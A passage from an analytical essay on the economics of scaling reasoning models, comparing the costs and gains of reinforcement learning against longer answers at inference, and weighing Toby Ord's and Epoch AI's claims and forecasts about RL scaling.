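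The two costs don't always fall at the same rate, though. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew only 2.6-fold. Generating tokens became about 1.8 times cheaper relative to raw computation. RL gets only part of that saving, because it also updates the model. In Xiaomi's RL run for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, rollouts and graders made up 56.5% of the cost. If they and the longer answers became 1.8 times cheaper, and the rest of the run cost the same, the break-even would rise from 4.2 billion to about 5.6 billion questions.

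Timing makes a bigger difference. A developer pays for RL at today's prices but pays for longer answers at the prices of the day on which users ask. Suppose use stays level and the cost of an answer falls by a factor f every year. If the inference bill currently runs at I dollars a year, all future answers of the present length cost I / ln f in total, and making them 3.16 times as long adds 2.16 times that amount:

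| Yearly fall in the cost of an answer | Total extra cost of longer answers, forever |
|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.94 times one year's bill at today's prices |
| Fivefold | 1.3 times |
| 40%, as in Zhu's index | 4.2 times |

An RL step that costs twice the annual inference bill would never pay for itself at the two faster rates of price decline, but at Zhu's rate it would in about 15 months. The estimates of falling prices therefore matter a great deal for expensive RL steps, but hardly at all for a step that pays for itself in days. For the $9 billion step at the GPT-5 rate, a tenfold yearly fall would lengthen the payback from a little over four months to about nine, if use stayed level. Growth in use shortens the payback, and at OpenAI it has been strong enough to make the bill rise.

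### Early replacement and reuse

A model's useful life can also be too short to earn back what was spent developing it. GPT-5 remained OpenAI's flagship for only four months, and Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. They estimate that OpenAI earned about $2 billion from its products in those four months after paying for inference, compared with the roughly $5 billion it had spent on R&D in the four months before the launch. Spending less on RL and more on inference would not necessarily have been better, because longer answers would have had to earn back their cost in the same four months, and that cost would have come directly out of the $2 billion.

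The RL gain can outlast the model if the developer distils it into the next one. Suppose GPT-5's successor had kept the whole gain from a $9 billion RL step and been used just as much for another 127 days. Over both periods, longer answers would have cost about $17 billion extra, nearly twice as much as the RL step. The cost of distillation, and any part of the gain the new model failed to learn, would reduce the saving from RL. The developer could also distil what a model produces with longer thinking, so that gain can carry over too.

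Rivals can use distillation too. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If a competitor can copy much of an RL gain this way and sell it more cheaply, customers may leave before the developer has earned back its costs. The developer can stop paying for longer answers when customers leave, but it can't recover what it has already spent on RL.

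## Can RL's gains be bought without paying for longer answers too?

The first reasoning models needed both RL and longer answers to get most of their improvement, but payback times are calculated as if a developer pays for one or the other.

### How much of the gain remains at equal tokens?

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord split the improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, into two parts. He plotted its benchmark scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, and drew a straight line through them. The gain from RL at equal tokens is the vertical distance from the score of the model that Anthropic probably started from up to this line. The rest of the improvement, from that point on the line to the reasoning model's best score, comes from longer answers.

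| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contests) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers were about 30 times as long as the starting model's on MATH level 5 and more than 10 times as long on GPQA Diamond. The 92% for the practice contests is probably too high, because the starting model scored close to zero there and a straight line can't continue below zero. Ord also tried S-curves, and RL's part was still much smaller than the part from longer answers.

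Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, whose data Ord used, had attributed about half of the gain to RL. They compared the starting model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking turned off, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were still about twice as long. On Ord's line for MATH level 5, doubling the length alone adds nearly 6 points, so their comparison would attribute about 12 of the 34 points to RL instead of 6. Ord's method has a similar but smaller weakness, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet has no score at the starting model's length and he has to extend the line to answers half as long as the model's shortest ones.

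Ord also has to assume which model Anthropic started from. He follows Ho and Berg in choosing the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but says only that this is likely. If Anthropic improved that model in other ways before applying RL, some of the 6 points came from those improvements and RL contributed even less.

The order of the two steps matters more. Ord adds RL first and longer answers afterwards. Suppose someone instead first gave the starting model 30 times the inference compute, perhaps by having it write 30 answers and taking the most common one, and its score rose by *x* points. RL would then account for the remaining 34 − *x* points. If *x* is 28, the order makes no difference and a developer can buy the two gains separately. If *x* is zero, RL and longer answers are what economists call complements, because each is worth more with the other. RL then adds 6 points to a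 model that gives short answers and 34 points to one that gives long answers, while longer answers add nothing without RL.

Ord's data don't include *x*, but he says RL taught the model to use long chains productively, which implies that *x* is well below 28. His 82% is therefore a poor measure of how much of the gain is due to inference, though it does show how much of it a customer can get only by paying for more tokens.

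### What does the joint bill look like?

Take a developer that has spent $100 million on pretraining and expects to spend $500 million on inference. It adds RL at 1% of the cost of pretraining, Ord's rough figure for the first reasoning models:

| | Training | Inference | Total | Gain on MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | $100 million | $500 million | $600 million | – |
| RL, answers of the same length | $101 million | $500 million | $601 million | 6 points |
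| RL, answers 3 times as long | $101 million | $1.5 billion | $1.6 billion | 15 points |
| RL, answers 30 times as long | $101 million | $15 billion | $15.1 billion | 34 points |

(The 15 points come from Ord's line, on which tripling the length adds about 9.)

The developer gets 28 of the 34 points only if it also pays for the inference that longer answers require. Together, the RL and the longer answers cost an extra $14.5 billion, or about $430 million per point. Dividing all 34 points by the RL budget alone gives 34 points per million dollars, which makes the gains look far cheaper than they are because it leaves out the inference bill.

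No developer would give every user answers 30 times as long. Users who leave thinking off still get most or all of the gain measured at equal token counts. If the questions that warrant the longer answers make up 2% of the original inference bill, the extra inference costs $290 million instead of $14.5 billion. That is still 290 times the cost of the RL, and only those answers get the full 34 points.

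A developer could also use the gain at equal tokens to save money. On Ord's line, doubling the length of answers adds about 6 points, so the reasoning model might match the starting model's score with half the tokens. With a $500 million inference bill, $1 million of RL would then save $250 million. I couldn't defend that number with Ord's chart alone, because the estimate extends his line to answers a quarter as long as the shortest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote.

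But developers do find such savings. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

### Does RL raise a ceiling that inference can't pass?

In the forum discussion of Ord's later essay, the commenter who expected users to pay more for harder tasks also objected to the exchange rate between RL and inference. They argued that RL raises the highest score a model can reach with more inference, so no amount of inference can replace RL for scores above the old maximum. Their example was that GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 when both use a great deal of inference.

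A pair of invented curves shows how this affects the exchange rate. Let *x* be the inference compute per answer, and let the score be 60% · *x*/(1 + *x*) before RL and 80% · *x*/(1 + *x*) after it:

| Inference per answer after RL | Score after RL | Inference needed for that score without RL | RL is worth a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 53% | 8 | 4 |
| 2.8 | 59% | 56 | 20 |
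| 3 | 60% | no amount is enough | undefined |

The same round of RL is equivalent to doubling inference in the top row, and to increasing it twentyfold just below the ceiling of the model with less RL. From 60% upwards, no amount of extra inference can replace the RL. A fixed rule such as "10,000 times the RL for 100 times the inference" can hold only well below that ceiling.

The commenter proposed a test using Grok 4, which probably had at least 10,000 times as much RL as some earlier version of itself. By Ord's rule, that earlier version should match Grok 4 if xAI lets it think ten times as long and runs ten copies in parallel, but the commenter clearly doubted that it would.

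Ord replied that RL does make more inference useful, and that this had been his point. Since most of the benefit comes through longer chains, RL doesn't avoid a rising cost per answer. He didn't say whether the earlier Grok would catch up. By his account it probably wouldn't, because it would lack the training to use the extra tokens well.

The commenter found this reasonable, but less contrarian than parts of the essay, such as a line about losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Ord conceded the line came across more strongly than he had intended. By then both thought RL matters largely because it makes more inference useful. The commenter expected the next three orders of magnitude of RL to help at least as much as the last three, by making even longer chains useful, but Ord expected progress to slow, partly because he doubted users would pay for those chains.

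Epoch AI holds nearly the same position. It accepts that RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, including many of the tasks that the research organisation METR uses to measure how long a job an AI system can complete. But such tasks often need more steps, and RL doesn't seem to fit more steps into a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A model therefore still needs a long answer to use its new skill.

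Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that not all of this should count as inference scaling. A bigger job takes a model more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours. Over a range of task lengths, the model's cost stays at a constant fraction of the human cost, and more capable models extend that range. If a model does a $100 job for $2 and a $1,000 job for $20, the larger job costs ten times as much to run, but the model still costs 2% of what a person would.

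That is a good reason not to blame RL for every increase in token use, but it doesn't apply to Ord's benchmark figures, where the answers get longer while the problems stay the same. A customer who pays 30 times as much for an answer to the same mathematics problem is paying for a better chance that it's correct.

### What happens when a model gets 1,024 attempts?

A developer can also use inference compute to run a model many times on the same question. Cheng and colleagues measured how RL changes the results. They tested Qwen3-14B-Base, the model from their scaling runs, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which they trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. For each model, they compared the share of test problems it solved in one attempt with the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

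Most often, RL raised the share of problems solved in one attempt and lowered the share solved within 1,024, especially in mathematics. This can happen because an average success rate doesn't show how success is spread across problems. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of its attempts. One attempt at each problem solves 5 on average, and 1,024 attempts at each almost certainly solve all 100. If RL raises the success rate to 50% on 80 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20, one attempt at each solves 40 on average, but 1,024 attempts at each solve only 80.

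The researchers found signs of such narrowing in the answers themselves. The Qwen model answered each of 240 questions 16 times before RL on mathematics and 16 times after, and a language model grouped the answers by approach. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding problem, the original model used three approaches across its 16 answers, while the RL model used one of them, binary search, in all 16.

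On a task called BoxNet, RL had the opposite effect. RL on mathematics raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. The Gemma model also solved more within 1,024 attempts after RL, but it did worse with one.

A model doesn't need to learn anything new for this to happen. If it uses the right approach once in 4,096 attempts on average, it has only a 22% chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the rate to one in a hundred, the chance is nearly 100%. Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model in which RL only changes how often a language model chooses each approach. They also found that 12.7% of the RL model's answers used an approach that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. That is weak evidence of a new ability, because an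 approach the original model uses 4% of the time has about an even chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

In these results, the cost of replacing RL with more attempts depends heavily on the score to be matched. To match the RL model's 9.9% on BoxNet, the original model needs at least three attempts, because two can at most double its 3.8%. Its score rose by an average of about 3 points per doubling between one attempt and 1,024, which suggests that about four would be enough. To match the RL model's 51%, it would need around 50,000 attempts if its score kept rising at that rate. At one cent per attempt, that is $500 per problem, compared with about $10 for the RL model. The $500 is a rough extrapolation. The original model's score may level off before it reaches 51%, but it could also start rising faster, so its 34% is not proof of a ceiling.

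On the mathematics tests where RL lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, it still raised the share solved in one. The original model is therefore the better choice on those tests for a developer willing to pay for 1,024 attempts per problem. Whether RL raises or lowers the share solved within 1,024 attempts can also depend on the training problems. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, RL on mathematics alone and RL on mathematics and code moved that share in opposite directions.

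Extra attempts are useful only if the developer can pick out the right one, for instance by having a program check a formal proof. For other questions, the developer can take the most common answer, but that often fails on the problems where many attempts would help. If a model is right 5% of the time and makes the same mistake 30% of the time, the mistake will be the most common answer no matter how many attempts the model makes. If RL raises the 5% to 50%, the most common answer will be right, but by then a single attempt is often good enough. For most chatbot users, who ask questions that no program can check, more attempts are therefore a much weaker substitute for RL than the results within 1,024 attempts suggest.

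### When does RL have a price of its own?

A developer can price RL separately from inference if it measures the gain at a fixed number of tokens and if the older model could have reached the same score with more inference. The o1 chart may not meet the first condition. If o1's answers grew longer during RL, as R1's did, the extra length produced some of the rise in the RL panel. Suppose the answers tripled in length while RL compute went up a hundredfold. At 30 points per tenfold increase in inference, the extra length would explain about 14 of the 33 points gained. At equal tokens, RL would then have added only 9 points per tenfold increase, and matching the gain from 100 times the inference would take over a million times the RL compute instead of 10,000 times.

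The comparison between o1 and o3 is better evidence because it uses measured token counts. In it, o3 needs about a third of o1's tokens to reach the same score, which supports Ord's original ratio. This also gives some support to a view Ord was arguing against, that the jump in token use happened once and further gains will come from RL itself. When customers are already paying for long chains of thought, a model that needs a third of the tokens can match the old score for a third of the price, if the price per token stays the same. Or it can use as many tokens as before and score about 14 points higher on a test like the AIME. By comparison, the first round of RL gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 4 points at equal tokens on its practice contests.

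The two comparisons involve different companies and tests, and other improvements may have inflated both gains. A large AI company could settle this by saving copies of one model at several points during RL and testing each copy at the same token limits.

For work that the older model can't do however long its answers are, the developer can compare the combined cost of RL and inference with what the work is worth, without knowing how much inference one unit of RL replaces. Suppose $90 million of extra RL lets a model do a job that no earlier model could do, and each job takes $20 of inference. The total cost is $110 per job over a million jobs, or $920 per job over 100,000. If customers pay $500 per job, the developer makes money with a million jobs and loses money with 100,000.

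## Which published conclusions survive when the two measures are kept apart?

Ord's claim that RL scales poorly is about its gain per tenfold increase in compute, and it is as reliable as the o1 and o3 charts it is based on. In the same essay he calls past RL a good deal, and he doesn't conclude that developers wasted their money.

### Does poor scaling make RL a bad buy?

Some readers have drawn a conclusion that Ord avoids. Aigazine, an online magazine, repeats his factors of 10,000 for RL and 100 for inference, then claims that improving how models think while answering "delivers better results with dramatically less computational cost". That would follow only if both factors multiplied the same budget. If a developer has spent $10,000 on RL and expects to spend $100 million on inference, multiplying the RL by 10,000 adds about $100 million in costs, while multiplying the inference by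 100 adds $9.9 billion.

OpenAI has already paid for a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, the range covered by the training curve for o1 and o3. According to Ord, people widely believe that RL used much less compute than pretraining even at the top of that range. The increase therefore probably cost OpenAI less than the base model did, even though a factor of 10,000 makes RL sound hopeless.

Aigazine also presents o1 as the example of RL and o3 as the example of inference scaling. Both models were trained with RL, and o3 had about ten times as much, so at least part of the gain the magazine credits to inference came from extra RL.

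Epoch AI is better known than the magazine, and its reply to Ord uses wording that invites the same mistake. Epoch AI writes that scaling inference often seems "more efficient" than scaling RL for tasks a model can solve by thinking longer. The reply doesn't compare budgets, so the evidence supports this only in the sense that inference needs fewer tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Epoch AI would have a fair answer to a reader who took "more efficient" to mean "cheaper", because it points out a few lines later that serving more users spreads the cost of training but not the cost of inference.

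The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* summarises Ord's earlier essay on how little information RL provides. According to this summary, RL is inefficient and also generalises less than pretraining, which makes it "even more costly per unit of general intelligence gain".

That essay measures efficiency in information per hour of training, and information doesn't convert into ability at a fixed rate. A commenter under Ord's later essay guessed that RL might have supplied a millionth of the information in o3's weights, yet o3 was clearly more than a millionth better than its predecessor, GPT-4o. DeepSeek's budget also supports this, since even by Epoch AI's estimate the RL that produced R1 cost only about 20% as much as pretraining.

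The argument about generalisation is harder to dismiss. If RL on mathematics mostly improves mathematics, a dollar spent on RL can add many points on the AIME and very few on tests of other subjects. Neither measure would show this, because both usually count points on a single test.

### Where does cheap RL end?

In October 2025 Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from another tenfold increase in RL compute, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The latter claim depends on how much spending already goes to RL. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, however steep the RL curve is.

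Ord has since revised his view of how much further RL can scale. The paper version, from November 2025, allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much RL. A hundredfold increase would not be cheap, since it would multiply total training cost by about 50 if RL and pretraining cost the same to begin with.

He gave a clearer version in early 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining. He argued that companies could then afford another tenfold increase, because GPT-4.5 had already been a tenfold step up in scale. If RL started at a tenth of pretraining, both increases together would multiply total training cost by ten, which is consistent with his GPT-4.5 comparison.

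All of this concerns what companies can afford to train. It doesn't tell a developer when to stop buying RL and pay for longer answers instead, because that depends on the inference bill. Take two developers that have each spent $100 million on pretraining and $100 million on RL. One expects to spend $50 million on inference and the other $5 billion:

| | Small inference bill | Large inference bill |
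|---|---|---|
| Expected inference spending | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Extra cost of ten times the RL | $900 million | $900 million |
| Extra cost of the same gain from longer answers | $108 million | $10.8 billion |

Both are exactly at parity, and both training bills would rise 5.5-fold. The first should lengthen its answers, and would have done better to start before reaching parity. The second should pay for the RL if it can raise the money.

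Ord could reply that he wrote "cheap", not "worthwhile", and his claim is correct as worded. He also considers the inference bill when he calls the step from o1 to o3 a great deal "for a company that deploys its model so widely", since the alternative was to triple the cost of every answer. But he doesn't repeat that comparison at parity, where he concludes that RL has become "too expensive to go much further". For a company with a large enough inference bill, even expensive RL can cost less than the extra inference.

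Even when RL is the cheaper option, a developer may not be able to afford it. The developer has to pay for RL before release, without knowing how many people will use the model, but can lengthen answers gradually and pay for the longer answers partly out of revenue. A cautious company might therefore stop scaling RL well before the break-even point.

### Could RL alone deliver another GPT-sized jump?

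Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take 1,000,000 times as much RL, which he says would also multiply the total training cost by 1,000,000.

Starting from parity, the second figure should be about 500,000. Ord illustrates his figure with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips. By that figure, xAI would have to replace each chip with five new data centres, each as large as the original, and use five years' worth of the world's electricity. The corrected figure halves this to two and a half data centres per chip and two and a half years of electricity, which is still infeasible.

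In a reply to a commenter, Ord put the increase in total training compute at 100,000-fold, without explaining the difference. That increase would still take half a data centre for each chip.

The exchange rate between RL and pretraining matters far more than a factor of two or ten. The table compares Ord's rate with the commenter Jacob's guesses. Its last column shows how long the growth would take if total training compute kept rising fourfold a year, which was Epoch AI's estimate of the trend in 2025:

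| Orders of magnitude of RL per order of pretraining | RL increase for a GPT-sized jump | Increase in total training compute, from parity | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (Jacob, lower guess) | 1,000x | 500x | 4.5 |
| 2 (Jacob, upper guess) | 10,000x | 5,000x | 6.1 |
| 3 (Ord) | 1,000,000x | 500,000x | 9.5 |

Four and a half years of growth is far from impossible if the growth lasts, but another commenter under Ord's essay doubted that it would. They put the recent pace at about twelvefold every two years and thought the industry could finance at most two or three more years of it. Three years at that pace would multiply total compute by about 42. If all the extra compute went to RL, a developer starting at parity would end up with about 80 times as much RL compute.

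That falls well short of the 1,000-fold increase in the table's most favourable row, so Ord's conclusion that RL alone won't soon produce a GPT-sized jump holds at all three exchange rates. His stronger claim, that such a jump looks infeasible, depends on the exchange rate he uses.

### Is inference the only kind of scaling left?

Ord concludes from the high cost of further RL that "inference-scaling" is "the remaining form of compute-scaling". That conclusion requires comparing the gain from spending the next dollar on RL with the gain from spending it on inference. The slopes can't be used for this comparison because they measure gains per tenfold increase in compute.

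One of his critics in the forum discussion almost made the same mistake. They wrote that developers obviously shouldn't use RL for a task that existing models can already do with more inference, but corrected themselves in brackets, adding that developers still should, "depending on how much you are spending on inference". That qualification is the per-dollar argument. If a million people a day need a task done, training a model to do it with a third of the tokens can be well worth the money, even though the old model could already do it.

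Ord's conclusion also leaves out pretraining. By his own ratios, a hundredfold increase in RL gives about the same gain as a 4.6-fold increase in pretraining. For a developer who spends equally on the two, the RL increase would multiply total training cost by about 50, and the pretraining increase by only 2.8. If his ratios are right, the obvious alternative to expensive RL is a bigger pretraining run. Ord sets this option aside because he thinks pretraining has stalled. He may be right, but then his ratio no longer describes the choice a developer faces, because it comes from earlier, more productive pretraining.

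By early 2026 he had largely changed his mind on this point. Elsewhere in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he predicts that companies will go back to getting what gains they can from more pretraining. He expects "a mixture of all three going forward" once they reach the best mix. He thinks the coming years will look partly like 2025 and partly like 2022 to 2024, when pretraining drove most of the progress. Comparing gains per dollar supports the same prediction, because a developer that keeps buying whichever gain is cheapest will usually end up spending on all three.

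Ord argues that inference is what remains after the one-off purchases have become too expensive, and that it soon becomes too expensive as well. He doubts that most users would pay for answers that cost 100 times as much, and he expects this to more or less stop compute scaling. How much that matters, he says, depends on how far inference still has to grow. Another factor of 100 would make little difference to the wider picture, but a factor of 1,000 or 1,000,000 would be a serious problem.

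Ord's narrower claim in the same discussion holds up better. It says that if pretraining is slowing, AI companies currently have no way to scale compute effectively through one-off training costs alone. This requires only that large gains from RL come with longer answers, which Epoch AI accepts and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet results support. Inference doesn't also have to give the largest gain per dollar. But o3 needed only a third of o1's tokens to reach the same score, so "effectively" has to be read as allowing for moderate gains from training.

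The essay ends by saying that AI companies "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. The paper's wording is weaker: they "may be losing" it. Slopes and costs can't settle this claim, because it also depends on what counts as intelligence. Ord counts a better answer after longer thought as extra time, not extra intelligence. Someone who counts it as intelligence could accept all his numbers and still reject this claim.

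### How long do cheap early gains last?

People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that gains from RL will stay as cheap as the early ones. The best-known example of cheap early gains comes from Amodei, who remarked on the huge gains from spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million.

Suppose raising RL spending from $100,000 to $1 million added 15 points to a test score, or about 17 points per additional million dollars. On a log-linear curve, raising spending from $100 million to $1 billion would also add 15 points, because it is another tenfold increase. Assuming a constant gain per dollar would instead give an increase of 15,000 points.

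Amodei avoids this mistake. He describes early 2025 as a "crossover point", when a powerful new method was still near the bottom of its scaling curve. He said the low price explained why several companies could suddenly build good reasoning models, and warned that this "will rapidly cease to be true". His general example of scaling is log-linear too. A $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. The first 20-point improvement costs an extra $9 million, and the second costs another $90 million.

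Better methods bring these prices down. Amodei guessed that innovations were making training about four times as efficient each year. At that rate, it takes about 20 months for a tenfold step to cost as little as the step before it. OpenAI released o3, which used ten times as much RL compute as o1, only four months after o1. A company moving that fast pays more for each point even as its methods improve. Amodei also expected companies to spend the savings on smarter models.

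Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* uses the early prices properly. DeepSeek had spent an estimated $1 million or so on RL for R1, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining. The paper concluded that these companies could afford to raise their RL budgets by a few more orders of magnitude, and it expected much better results soon. That prediction relies on the gain per tenfold increase, since the low initial spending explains only why companies could afford the next few increases.

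### What did the slowdown forecast predict?

In May 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated how long labs could afford rapid increases in RL compute. If it kept growing tenfold every three to five months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would catch up with the largest total training budgets within perhaps a year. After that it could grow only as fast as those budgets, about fourfold a year. The tenfold rate came from a single pair of models, and You presented the calculation as an illustration of what would happen if that rate continued.

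When RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it increases by three orders of magnitude a year, which adds 45 points at 15 points per order of magnitude. If growth slowed to fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, RL compute would add only 9 points a year. Each tenfold increase would still add 15 points, but the yearly gain would be a fifth as large because companies could no longer pay for faster growth.

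You was cautious about what this meant for the models, writing that progress "may slow down" after that point. It could stall earlier if developers ran short of suitable problems. It could also stay fast, because better data and algorithms might have caused most of the gains so far, and his calculation puts no limit on those.

Some of that care was lost in the press. Requiroso (2025) quotes You's sentence with its "may", but the headline is *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst*. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* was more accurate and presented both the tenfold and the fourfold growth as growth in compute. The distinction between compute and performance matters because a tenfold increase in RL compute doesn't make a model ten times better, but adds about 15 points on the o1 chart.

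### Did progress slow in 2026?

Epoch AI's main measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. As of early September 2026, the rate of increase had not changed.

The first year of that period gives a rough comparison. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and GPT-5 scored about 150 in August 2025, a gain of about 15 points a year. A straight line over the whole period rises 14 points a year, so a sharp slowdown after GPT-5 is unlikely. A mild one is possible, because o1-mini's score is uncertain by a few points and the rate up to GPT-5 could have been anywhere from 13 to 19 points a year.

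The headline's forecast, "will slow within 1 year", therefore did badly on this measure. You's own forecast is harder to judge. The index rose by 4.4 points from o1 to o3, while RL compute grew about tenfold. If RL compute had caused that whole rise and its growth had then slowed to fourfold a year, the index would have gained only about 2.6 points a year, rather than the 14 it did gain. So either RL compute kept growing much faster than fourfold a year, or other improvements caused most of the gain. We can't tell which from the index, because companies rarely publish their RL budgets.

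Even the speed-up that began in 2024 is hard to attribute to RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best description was one straight line for older models and a separate line for reasoning models that started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But companies began using more inference, more RL and reasoning tokens within the same few months, so a curve of scores over time can't separate their effects.

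The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, provides some evidence that RL contributed to the speed-up on the other three. It is a set of programming tasks on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Progress on it followed a single straight line, with no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on this kind of task. The other three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. This is the pattern one would expect if RL mainly improves what developers train for. The evidence is weak because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, and the limits on attempts and tools may also stop models from benefiting from extra inference.

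The index also doesn't account for the cost of achieving a score. If a new model scores five points higher but needs ten times as much compute per answer, the index still rises by five points. Ord made this argument about METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. He expected those measurements to keep rising partly because developers were spending more on inference, and a test that doesn't count costs would barely reflect the problem he was worried about. The index can therefore rise steadily while the gain per dollar falls.

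2026 is too early to test Ord's own forecast properly. At the start of the year, he expected "a bit of slowdown", possibly not much, and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought two more tenfold increases in RL were still possible and expected a large amount of new computing capacity to come into use. The straight-line trend up to September is slight evidence against his first prediction and almost no evidence about the second.
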